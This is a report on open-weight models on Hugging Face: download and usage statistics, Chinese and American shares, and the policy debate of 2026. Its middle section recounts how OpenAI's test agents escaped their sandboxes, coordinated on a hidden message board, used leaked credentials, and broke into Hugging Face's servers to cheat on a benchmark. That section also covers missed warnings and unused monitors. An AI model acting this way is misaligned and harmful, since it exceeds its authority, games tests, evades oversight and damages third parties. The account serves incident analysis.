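Other Chinese companies soon published far more. Baidu released nothing on the Hub in 2024 but more than 100 models and other repositories in 2025, according to Hugging Face's spring 2026 report. ByteDance and Tencent each published eight to nine times as much in 2025 as in 2024. Moonshot also moved away from a mostly closed approach between February and July 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*.

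R1 probably sped up this change more than it started it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks how open models ranked on Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, overtook the best American one there in December 2024, a month before R1 came out. Qwen 2.5, released that September, was already replacing Llama as the model people chose to fine-tune.

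In March 2025 the Chinese models in Lambert and Brand's survey had 97 million downloads and the American ones 177 million. A year later the Chinese models had 1.15 billion and the American ones 723 million. One company's models, Qwen, accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total. The other Chinese models had about 208 million downloads, less than a third of the American figure.

Chinese developers also published the largest models. In each of the first seven months of 2026, their largest new open model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, according to 华尔街见闻's account of Hugging Face's summer report. In five of those months, the largest original American model had fewer than 130 billion. Most American releases above 100 billion weights were fine-tuned, quantised or converted versions of Chinese models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* cites Cursor,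 an American programming tool whose Composer model is a fine-tuned version of a large Chinese one.

Licences made this easier. Of the 178 Chinese models above 20 billion weights released in those seven months, 81% had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, both of which allow commercial use and modification. Among American models of that size, 29% had one of these licences, 41% had custom terms and 30% stated no licence.

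### Counting whose models people download

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, had better records than most outsiders, because four of the authors worked at Hugging Face and the team could use its internal logs. They studied weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 in several steps:

1. They counted each user at most once a day, so a program that fetches the same model 500 times in an afternoon adds one download.
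2. They left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. This removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the Hub but only 2.4% of downloads.
3. For many results, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. Some software keeps fetching old models that nobody is really using. For example, the automated tests of vLLM, a program for running language models, download a small Meta model from 2022.
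4. They credited each model to its uploader, and each organisation to the country of its headquarters. They gave individual users no country, to protect their privacy. For some results they passed the credit for a derivative up to whoever made the original.
5. They picked out every model that had been among the 200 most downloaded in any week, 2,875 in all, and paid trained annotators to record details such as its training data.

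Among those 2,875 models, the share of downloads going to companies fell by almost half:

| Type of developer | Share of downloads up to 2022 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Community groups | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 5.4% |

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of all downloads. Then Stable Diffusion came out, and thousands of people began uploading adapters for particular artistic styles. Hobbyists could afford to train an adapter, whereas few people could afford to train a language model.

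The companies' 37% is a share of downloads, although both the study and Hugging Face's spring report call it a share of "development". Many volunteers only repackage models that companies have trained. In the year to August 2025, the most downloaded account for models less than a year old belonged to the community around LM Studio, a desktop program for running models. The account offers compressed copies of other developers' models and had 16.4% of the downloads, more than DeepSeek's and Qwen's own accounts combined (14.2%). The table seems to credit such copies to the volunteers. If so, it shows that companies lost much of their control over distribution, but it is weaker evidence of who trains the models.

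The team also measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, calculated by squaring each competitor's market share and adding the results. The index would be 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if ten developers each had a tenth of downloads, and 1 if a single developer had them all. It fell steeply after 2022 but began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen gained users.

Up to 2022, 79% of downloads went to models whose developers had disclosed their training data and made it available. In 2025, about 40% did. The decline is partly due to a change in the kind of model people download. The most popular models used to be mostly small ones like BERT, which Google trained on books and Wikipedia, while developers of newer chat and image models usually don't share their training data.

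### What derivatives inherit

Family trees show which models people build on, while downloads show only which files they fetch. In their study of 1.86 million models, Laufer and colleagues used the base-model field to link derivatives to their parents. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of these, 18 were made directly from it, 5 by fine-tuning and 13 by quantisation. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own.

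The researchers then measured how much related models resemble each other, using the tags and other machine-readable details on their pages. They counted the terms in each model's details, gave more weight to rare terms, and calculated how closely two models' lists matched. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, and two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than either was to the parent. If people changed models in random directions, siblings would resemble each other less than they resemble the parent, so the makers of derivatives must be making many of the same changes.

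Models derived from multilingual ones tend to have pages that list only English. The paper takes this as a sign of a large market for English products, though volunteers may list only the language they tested. The method compares the models' descriptions, not their weights, so a derived model whose page omits French may still write good French.

Few models appear in a public app, or Space. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2.56 million models and 1.06 million Spaces on the Hub in February 2026. It counts a link whenever a Space's details name a model, and reports 667,817 links. Even if each link led to a different model, only 26% of models would appear in a Space. The true share is much smaller, because most links lead to a limited set of models.

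The models used in Spaces, the apps hosted on Hugging Face, are often different from the ones people fine-tune. Models were more likely to appear in a Space when their pages stated a task, a software library and a licence. Documentation may help people use a model, but developers who document their models carefully may also make better ones. Many Spaces are brief demonstrations, and the study could not include products that companies run elsewhere.

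### How few models get the downloads

Between January and August 2026 the number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million. According to theCUBE Research, drawing on the summer report's figures, 1.5% of them account for 99.2% of downloads:

- 1.5% of 2.96 million ≈ 44,000 repositories, which share 99.2% of downloads
- 98.5% of 2.96 million ≈ 2.92 million repositories, which share 0.8%

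On average, a repository in the smaller group has about 8,000 times as many downloads as one in the larger group. Some of the 2.92 million repositories are backups, student exercises or failed experiments that their owners never expected anyone else to use.

Other published figures on concentration are less reliable. The summer report found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, which leaves about 426,000 with 200 or more. A year earlier, Longpre and colleagues had found 851,000 such models, even after removing repeat downloads. Lifetime downloads cannot fall, so the two counts follow different rules unless people deleted hundreds of thousands of these models. The spring report attributed 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for their 2,875 annotated models, so the spring report probably applied it to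 the wrong group.

Separate data support the general picture. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top 100 had 53.4% of the group's downloads, and a single model had 9.1%.

This concentration makes the Hub easier to supervise than its size suggests. People download 44,000 models in significant numbers, about 180 for each Hugging Face employee, and checking those would cover nearly all downloads. It would still miss a dangerous model on the day somebody uploads it. It would also miss models that can do harm with only a handful of downloads, such as a deepfake model of a private person.

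### Famous large models and little-known small ones

The model with 9.1% of the downloads in Friedman's sample, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has about 23 million weights. It turns a sentence into a list of 384 numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It cannot hold a conversation, but a company can use it to search its documents by comparing the list for a customer's question with the lists for thousands of paragraphs. Programs like this often run in the background, and their users may never learn the model's name.

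People downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2 1.55 billion times in the first seven months of 2026, but it had only 5,156 likes, or one for every 300,000 downloads. Kimi K3, Moonshot's model with 2.8 trillion weights, had one like for every 60 downloads. Only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked.

Among models of known size, 83% of lifetime downloads went to those with fewer than one billion weights and 1% to those with more than 100 billion. In another analysis, of the 50 most downloaded accounts, Hugging Face put the share for models below one billion weights at 92%.

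The summer report also found that none of the 25 most downloaded models was from 2026 and that 13 dated from 2022. Some of those 13 are probably older. Laufer and colleagues explain that Hugging Face began recording creation dates in March 2022 and gave every earlier model the date when recording began.

New models get most of their likes soon after launch, when people are talking about them. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the Hub, according to 凤凰网. Active interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to the spring report. Downloads come mostly from software that is already running, and its owners have little reason to replace a search model that works.

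Developers differ in which of these markets they serve. Models with more than 70 billion weights accounted for almost all of MiniMax's downloads in 2026, 88% of Moonshot's and 55% of DeepSeek's, but almost none of Google's or Microsoft's. Qwen publishes models of nearly every size. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models together had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than all the models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

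Small models also have an advantage in these totals because there are so many of them. Lambert and Brand therefore compared each model's downloads with a target for its size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs. American companies publish fewer large models, but they can still produce popular ones.

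### What downloads miss

Counting each user once a day doesn't remove all automatic downloads, because a nightly test is still counted every time it runs. Longpre and colleagues therefore excluded models more than a year old, but that also removes all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which many companies actually use. So their figures are better evidence of which new models people try than of which models they rely on.

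Download counts understate the use of large models. Suppose a cloud company copies Kimi K3 to its own storage and uses that copy to answer a million questions a day. The Hub may record one download, far fewer than for a tiny model that is downloaded only by a test that runs every night. The Hub's count also excludes downloads from ModelScope and other sites.

Companies can also cite whichever total is most favorable to them. In August 2026 Alibaba claimed that people had downloaded its models more than 3 billion times in six months. Fortune (2026) compared this with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, but those two figures came from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's summer report put Qwen's downloads at 2.05 billion, almost five times Google's total, so Alibaba's lead is real, though smaller than its own figure implies. Counts of Qwen's derivatives also differ. According to Constellation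 Research, Hugging Face's summer report found 151,448. Hugging Face's autumn report found more than 170,000, while Alibaba's own figure in August was over 300,000.

Lambert and Brand argue that these errors do not change the broad trends, because every available measure of use moves in the same direction. Their argument is reasonable for the national trend, since Chinese models also gained on OpenRouter. It is weaker for individual developers, because Qwen leads by far in downloads while DeepSeek led among open models on OpenRouter.

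### Is a copy of a Qwen model Chinese?

The Chinese share of downloads depends heavily on whether copies of a model are credited to the uploader or the original developer. Suppose people download a Qwen model 100 times, 30 times from Alibaba's page and 70 times from the page of an American volunteer who uploaded a quantised copy. Counting by uploader gives China 30 downloads, and counting by original developer gives it 100.

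In the year to August 2025, several of the most downloaded new models on Hugging Face were repackaged or compressed copies of other developers' models. The makers of the image program ComfyUI had repackaged Wan 2.1, Alibaba's video generator, and volunteers had compressed a small Qwen model and a small Llama.

Longpre and colleagues put China's share of downloads that year at 17.1% and the American share at 15.8%. Individual users accounted for 33.8% and international online groups for 23.8%. These last two shares, 57.6% of downloads in total, were not attributed to any country, so either China or the United States could have been far ahead, depending on whose models those users and groups had copied.

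The team's public dashboard shows a very different split, with China at 44.2% and the United States at 27.9%, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. The dashboard uses public data that still include repeat downloads. It probably also credits copies differently, because individual users' share drops to 13.9%.

Hugging Face's spring report put the Chinese share of downloads at 41%. According to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, this covers February 2025 to February 2026, when the American share was 36.5%. That leaves 22.5% for Europe, volunteers and everyone else. But Hugging Face's report also attributes about half of all downloads over four years to individuals and groups with no clear location. Hugging Face therefore probably credited many copies to the original developer, or left them out, when it calculated the 41%.

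| Source | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | New models, year to August 2025, with repackagers counted separately | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The Decoder | Popular new models on the public dashboard | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face and daily.dev | Downloads, February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, total from November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

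China leads in every row, but its lead ranges from 1 to 21 percentage points. Whom to credit depends on the question. Somebody worried that Chinese developers may have built political bias into their models should credit the original developer, because a quantised copy keeps most of what the model learned. The uploader matters more if the worry is a hidden program in the file.

### Open and closed models in everyday use

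OpenRouter records requests instead of downloads, so its data shows how people use large models. In Lambert and Brand's data, the Chinese share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37% to zero within a year. OpenRouter gave the researchers data on only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means that no Llama model was in that month's top ten.

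By July 2026 Chinese models led OpenRouter's overall ranking, which includes closed models. 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that the six most popular models all came from Chinese companies, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in seventh place. The ranking lists each model separately, so companies whose customers are spread across several models place lower. Google's models combined still received more requests that month than any other company's.

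Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because they found its range of models and customers too narrow and thought it favoured models that people cannot easily get elsewhere. A company that uses only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic and never appear in OpenRouter's figures, while someone who wants to compare five Chinese models has much more reason to use the service.

Vercel, an American company that hosts web applications, has a different group of customers, and open models handled almost a third of the AI requests on its platform in June 2026. The share of requests is a poor guide to the share of spending. If open models handle a third of requests and each of those requests costs a third as much as a request to a closed model, open models receive (1/3 × 1/3) ÷ (1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1) = 1/7, or about 14%, of the money.

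Broader estimates give closed models a larger share. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2025 study by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who found that closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's 2026 figures, from Mozilla, are almost the same. Tunguz, who follows OpenRouter's data closely, also describes open models as a fraction of overall use. So open models seem to have gained little of the whole market while becoming much more popular on OpenRouter.

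This could change as companies try to save money. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS reported in June 2026 that about 60% of businesses had limited their AI spending in some way. A common method is routing, which means sending simple tasks to a cheap model and keeping an expensive one for complicated reasoning, important code and long documents. In one software engineering test, GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks at an average of $3.99 per task, and Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. Each solved task therefore cost $5.78 with GLM-5.3 and $19.16 with Claude Fable 5.

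But many companies need more than a low price. Open models did far worse than closed ones on the scientific research tasks in Hugging Face's autumn report, and Mozilla estimates that they lag by about four months overall. Closed services also include support and contracts, which open weights alone don't provide. Hugging Face reported in the spring that more than 30% of the 500 largest American companies had verified accounts on the Hub, but a company with an account can still spend nearly all its AI budget on OpenAI.

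### Influence over builders and over users

The Hub has the most influence over people who build things with AI, affecting which model they start from, which file format they use and which version they can run. For example, the number of repositories that use GGUF, a format for running compressed models on ordinary computers, rose by 464% in the first seven months of 2026, while the total number of model repositories rose by 21.5%. Volunteers made most of the GGUF files, because few of the leading developers publish their own. People download GGUF versions of Qwen almost 40 million times a month, more than five times as often as those of Llama.

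Researchers rely on the Hub too. The number of scientific models published on the site between January and late November rose from about 6,200 in 2025 to 14,800 in 2026. The number of robotics datasets grew 15-fold in a year. A researcher who starts with Qwen because it is the usual choice inherits Alibaba's decisions about languages, training data and refusals.

Hugging Face makes few of the decisions about which models exist and what they learn. Alibaba decides what Qwen learns, for example, and volunteers decide which compressed versions exist. Hugging Face decides what may stay online, how search works and which numbers appear on a model's page. Those numbers may be its most direct influence, because developers and journalists use downloads and likes to judge success, although the two rankings have almost no models in common.

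The closed frontier labs have most of the money and a closer relationship with the people who use AI. When OpenAI changes ChatGPT's default model, the answers change for hundreds of millions of people, most of whom have never heard of the Hub. The labs can also learn from what their users ask, while DeepSeek cannot do this with copies of its models that people run themselves.

The closed labs are also becoming important on the Hub through their coding agents. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories. In July, Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 44.4% of agent traffic on the site, and OpenAI's Codex for 20.8%. Both normally run on their makers' closed models. An engineer who asks Claude Code to recommend an open model for a task may accept its first suggestion, so Anthropic's training can affect which open models people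 use.

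## July to November 2026: the intrusion into Hugging Face and the debate over restricting open weights

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that a system of AI agents had broken into its internal servers. Five days later OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own and had been looking for the answers to a test. Also on 16 July, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a cheap Chinese model that scored close to the best American ones. American officials began discussing whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and both the intrusion and the launch of Kimi K3 shaped the debate.

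### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack flawed software. To pass a task, an agent must exploit a flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the limit of its models' abilities, so it reduced their refusals and left out the filters it uses for customers. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. They could install software only through a shared service inside OpenAI's network.

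According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began during training, two months before the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on the shared service |
| 26 May | An agent gets onto the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents knocks out the shared service, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
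| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, but agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them with the others |
| 11–12 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having detected and contained the intrusion, makes it public |
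| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility |

An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset on the same platform.

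The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Most agents had already worked out the right flag from code published online, but some had read the paper describing the test and believed that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

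Some agents that read the message board called the activity unethical and did not take part. Another agent recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, but continued after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and had not yet established whether the intruder had reached customers' data. According to OpenAI's later, more detailed account, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one, obtained limited private data and took credentials for the staff messaging system. They also used four accounts on other companies' services and broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal,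 another AI cloud platform.

### Detection and repairs

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts, and this system flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. They advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. They also changed the alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day, which suggests weekend cover had been weaker.

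OpenAI took longer to realise what had happened. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk the company gave at a security conference in August. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials it found in an internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity, but its later timeline puts that discovery three days after Hugging Face's public announcement.

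An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May. The managers who dealt with the outage in July did not know about the board or grasp what it meant, so they let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes a separate test in which another internal model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create administrator credentials.

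OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That comparison is generous because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident.

OpenAI has since isolated its sandboxes more strictly and made this monitoring compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also locked away the research model's weights and began training models to stop when a task is impossible. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated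 the agents' behaviour separately and published their own report.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the intrusion. It also describes a class-action lawsuit accusing OpenAI of breaking a California law against computer intrusion.

### Why the defenders used a Chinese model

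Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 logged events to find out what the intruder had done. Staff first sent the logs to frontier models through the providers' commercial services. Those services blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the providers.

The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. Running the model themselves also kept the logs, and the credentials mentioned in them, inside the company.

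Smaller organisations may find this harder to copy. Below the announcement, one reader asked whether a firm without a rack of expensive processors could do anything useful with a much smaller model. Another replied that GLM-5.2 itself would run on four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers.

OpenAI offered a different solution by admitting Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which supports vetted security teams in using its models for defence. This helps organisations that join before they need it. But they would still have to send sensitive logs to an outside company, and in this case that company's agents had carried out the intrusion.

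### What the intrusion is evidence for

The facts most clearly support the view that OpenAI failed to contain its own agents. The company accepts this and has said that the incident should never have occurred. Keeping the weights private made no difference, because that protects against misuse by outsiders, and OpenAI's own agents did the damage from inside its network.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run before an attack. Its experience supports this, although it is only one case. It does not show that defenders need the weights of the most powerful models, since GLM-5.2 was good enough for the analysis despite being about four months behind the best closed models on AISI's short cyber tasks. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion before any provider blocked its requests, so the refusals slowed only the analysis. In OpenAI's statement, Clément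 Delangue concluded more broadly that AI safety requires open collaboration and "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Wider access would have helped Hugging Face analyze the logs, but it would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from leaving their sandbox.

Supporters of refusals can say that the filters worked as intended. A criminal might submit the same attack commands as Hugging Face's staff, and a provider that accepted everyone's word would help both. OpenAI had deliberately reduced refusals, so the intrusion can't show how often they stop criminals. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. That result is about models straying from their task, not people giving them malicious orders. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not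 an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

In July, the claim that open weights would soon give anyone such abilities was a forecast. The intruders were closed models, and a week after Hugging Face's announcement AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. OpenAI predicted in August that open models would soon catch up. AISI's December finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks makes that prediction more believable. Attackers would also need money, because the agents that did most of the damage used an unusually large amount of computation. But the aftermath does illustrate one disadvantage of open release. OpenAI could deactivate its research model and encrypt the weights, which would not have contained a model that others had already downloaded.

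### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

The US government had considered acting against Chinese open models before Kimi K3 appeared. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four proposals from 2025, based on anonymous sources:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access to them without a licence.
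- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an official warning about Chinese labs, to discourage American companies from using their models.
- The White House considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

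Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of them had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and Kimi K3 had strengthened the case of those who wanted restrictions. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a *New York Times* account of the discussions. Three senior officials debated how far the government should intervene: Susie Wiles, who is Trump's chief of staff, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

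Accounts differ on how much the closed labs were behind this. The *Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, publicly accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. OpenAI told the *Times* that both open and closed models have a role and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. Anthropic declined to comment to the paper, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already denied seeking a ban.

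Some of the confusion comes from using one name for two proposals. According to an interview published by CFR, the American foreign-policy institute, nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open weights in general; the concern was about Chinese models, most of which are open. But the two proposals could have much the same effect on an American start-up that relies on Qwen or Kimi. Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to the administration that they could not afford frontier models, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Suhail Doshi, who runs one such company, predicted that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of others.

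Meanwhile, the administration tried to treat open weights and alleged theft as separate issues. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, defends ordinary distillation but accuses Moonshot of secretly copying Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Bessent threatened sanctions over such copying. The allegation gave the government a possible reason to punish particular Chinese companies without restricting open weights for everyone. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

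### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories, including Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Mozilla, IBM, Nvidia and Black Forest Labs. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Amazon, AMD, GitHub, EleutherAI and Unsloth. Anthropic did not sign, nor did the leading Chinese developers, whose models had prompted the debate.

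The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, increase competition and give customers control over their data. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the model and altered versions are hard to trace. They answered that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Hugging Face's trouble with the logs is an example, although the letter does not mention the incident.

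The letter also defends distillation. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, calls this the letter's one surprising point. The signatories wanted the government to address unlawful copying through specific legal and commercial rules, without restricting the technique itself.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. Nvidia gains from any model that increases demand for its chips, and on 27 July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members call for regulatory support for open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". OpenAI's signing of the letter fits this pattern less well, since the company sells mainly closed models. But the letter is about American leadership and does not oblige anyone to publish a model, so a company could support it and still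 want restrictions on Chinese competitors.

Amodei replied the same day that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop terrorists or hostile governments, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear was an authoritarian state with the most powerful AI, and such a state could train its most dangerous model in secret.

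He asked the US to take three other measures: keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would make it harder for Moonshot and other Chinese developers to compete. Anthropic could therefore have lobbied for measures against Chinese rivals, as the *Times* reported, without ever seeking a ban on open weights.

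The third measure could also restrict open models, depending on what happens after a failed test, which Amodei did not specify. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that the government could make access to the American market conditional on passing. The developer of a closed model that failed could add safeguards and keep improving them after launch. The developer of an open model would have to show that its safeguards still work after strangers alter the model, and few existing methods can withstand that. Amodei thought there might be promising ways to make open models safer and wanted tests to settle the matter.

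He disagreed with the signatories mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, and gave biology as his example. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. The letter's evidence comes mostly from software, where defenders can find and repair flaws, so the intrusion into Hugging Face can't settle the question for biology either way.

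### A testing framework without open models

On 4 August White House officials met leading AI companies to discuss a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt open models. The Standard, citing Bloomberg, reported in *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* that the exemption would also cover Chinese open models.

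The framework lets companies submit closed models to the government for review before release. The White House did not plan to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly states that it is not to be read as a restriction on open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI policy at a lobbying firm, said that a voluntary scheme was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption might give Chinese open developers a boost that the administration did not want.

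The exemption leaves out the models for which a test before release would be most useful, because their developers can't withdraw them afterwards. However, Moonshot would have had little reason to submit a model voluntarily. CAISI can still test Chinese models once they are public, but by then others can download them too.

The administration had backed away from a ban without ruling one out. According to The Decoder's summary, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, and industry officials expected no severe measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September. The Decoder also relayed a report that the White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.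 Pressure continued in other ways, including limits on government purchases and new protections at Anthropic to make Claude harder to copy.

### The autumn's voluntary agreements

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised strong internal controls and an independent auditor to check whether they work. A board committee at each company would review the auditors' reports. Duball adds that the controls should monitor what models can do and prevent them from hacking into computer systems.

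These promises address the kind of failure that led to the July intrusion. An auditor might have asked why OpenAI was testing its most capable agents without its usual monitors. But the agreement has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Some of the companies had already taken or promised similar measures. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, citing the recent hacking incidents.

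Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open-weight models, took part. Mistral and the Chinese developers did not sign, and neither did Hugging Face, which Nvidia had agreed to buy that month. The steps NPR lists would apply to a company's own models and staff. They do not cover what a platform should do about dangerous models that other people upload.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, along with other companies and six countries, but Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the agreement lacked teeth.

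Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not oppose openness, and it expresses the signatories' shared interest in advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all". Government.nl's version, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

Mistral was the leading open developer to sign, and Microsoft, another signatory, owns the platform GitHub. Hugging Face is not among the companies Stanciuc names when introducing the agreement. The signatories also promised shutdown mechanisms. Mistral can shut down models on its own servers but not downloaded copies, and California's legislators faced the same problem with SB 1047.

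## Since September 2026: Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face. Nvidia is the dominant maker of AI chips, and several of the Hugging Face shareholders it is buying out compete with it. If the sale goes through, Nvidia will own the site where people look for models to run on every make of chip.

### The terms

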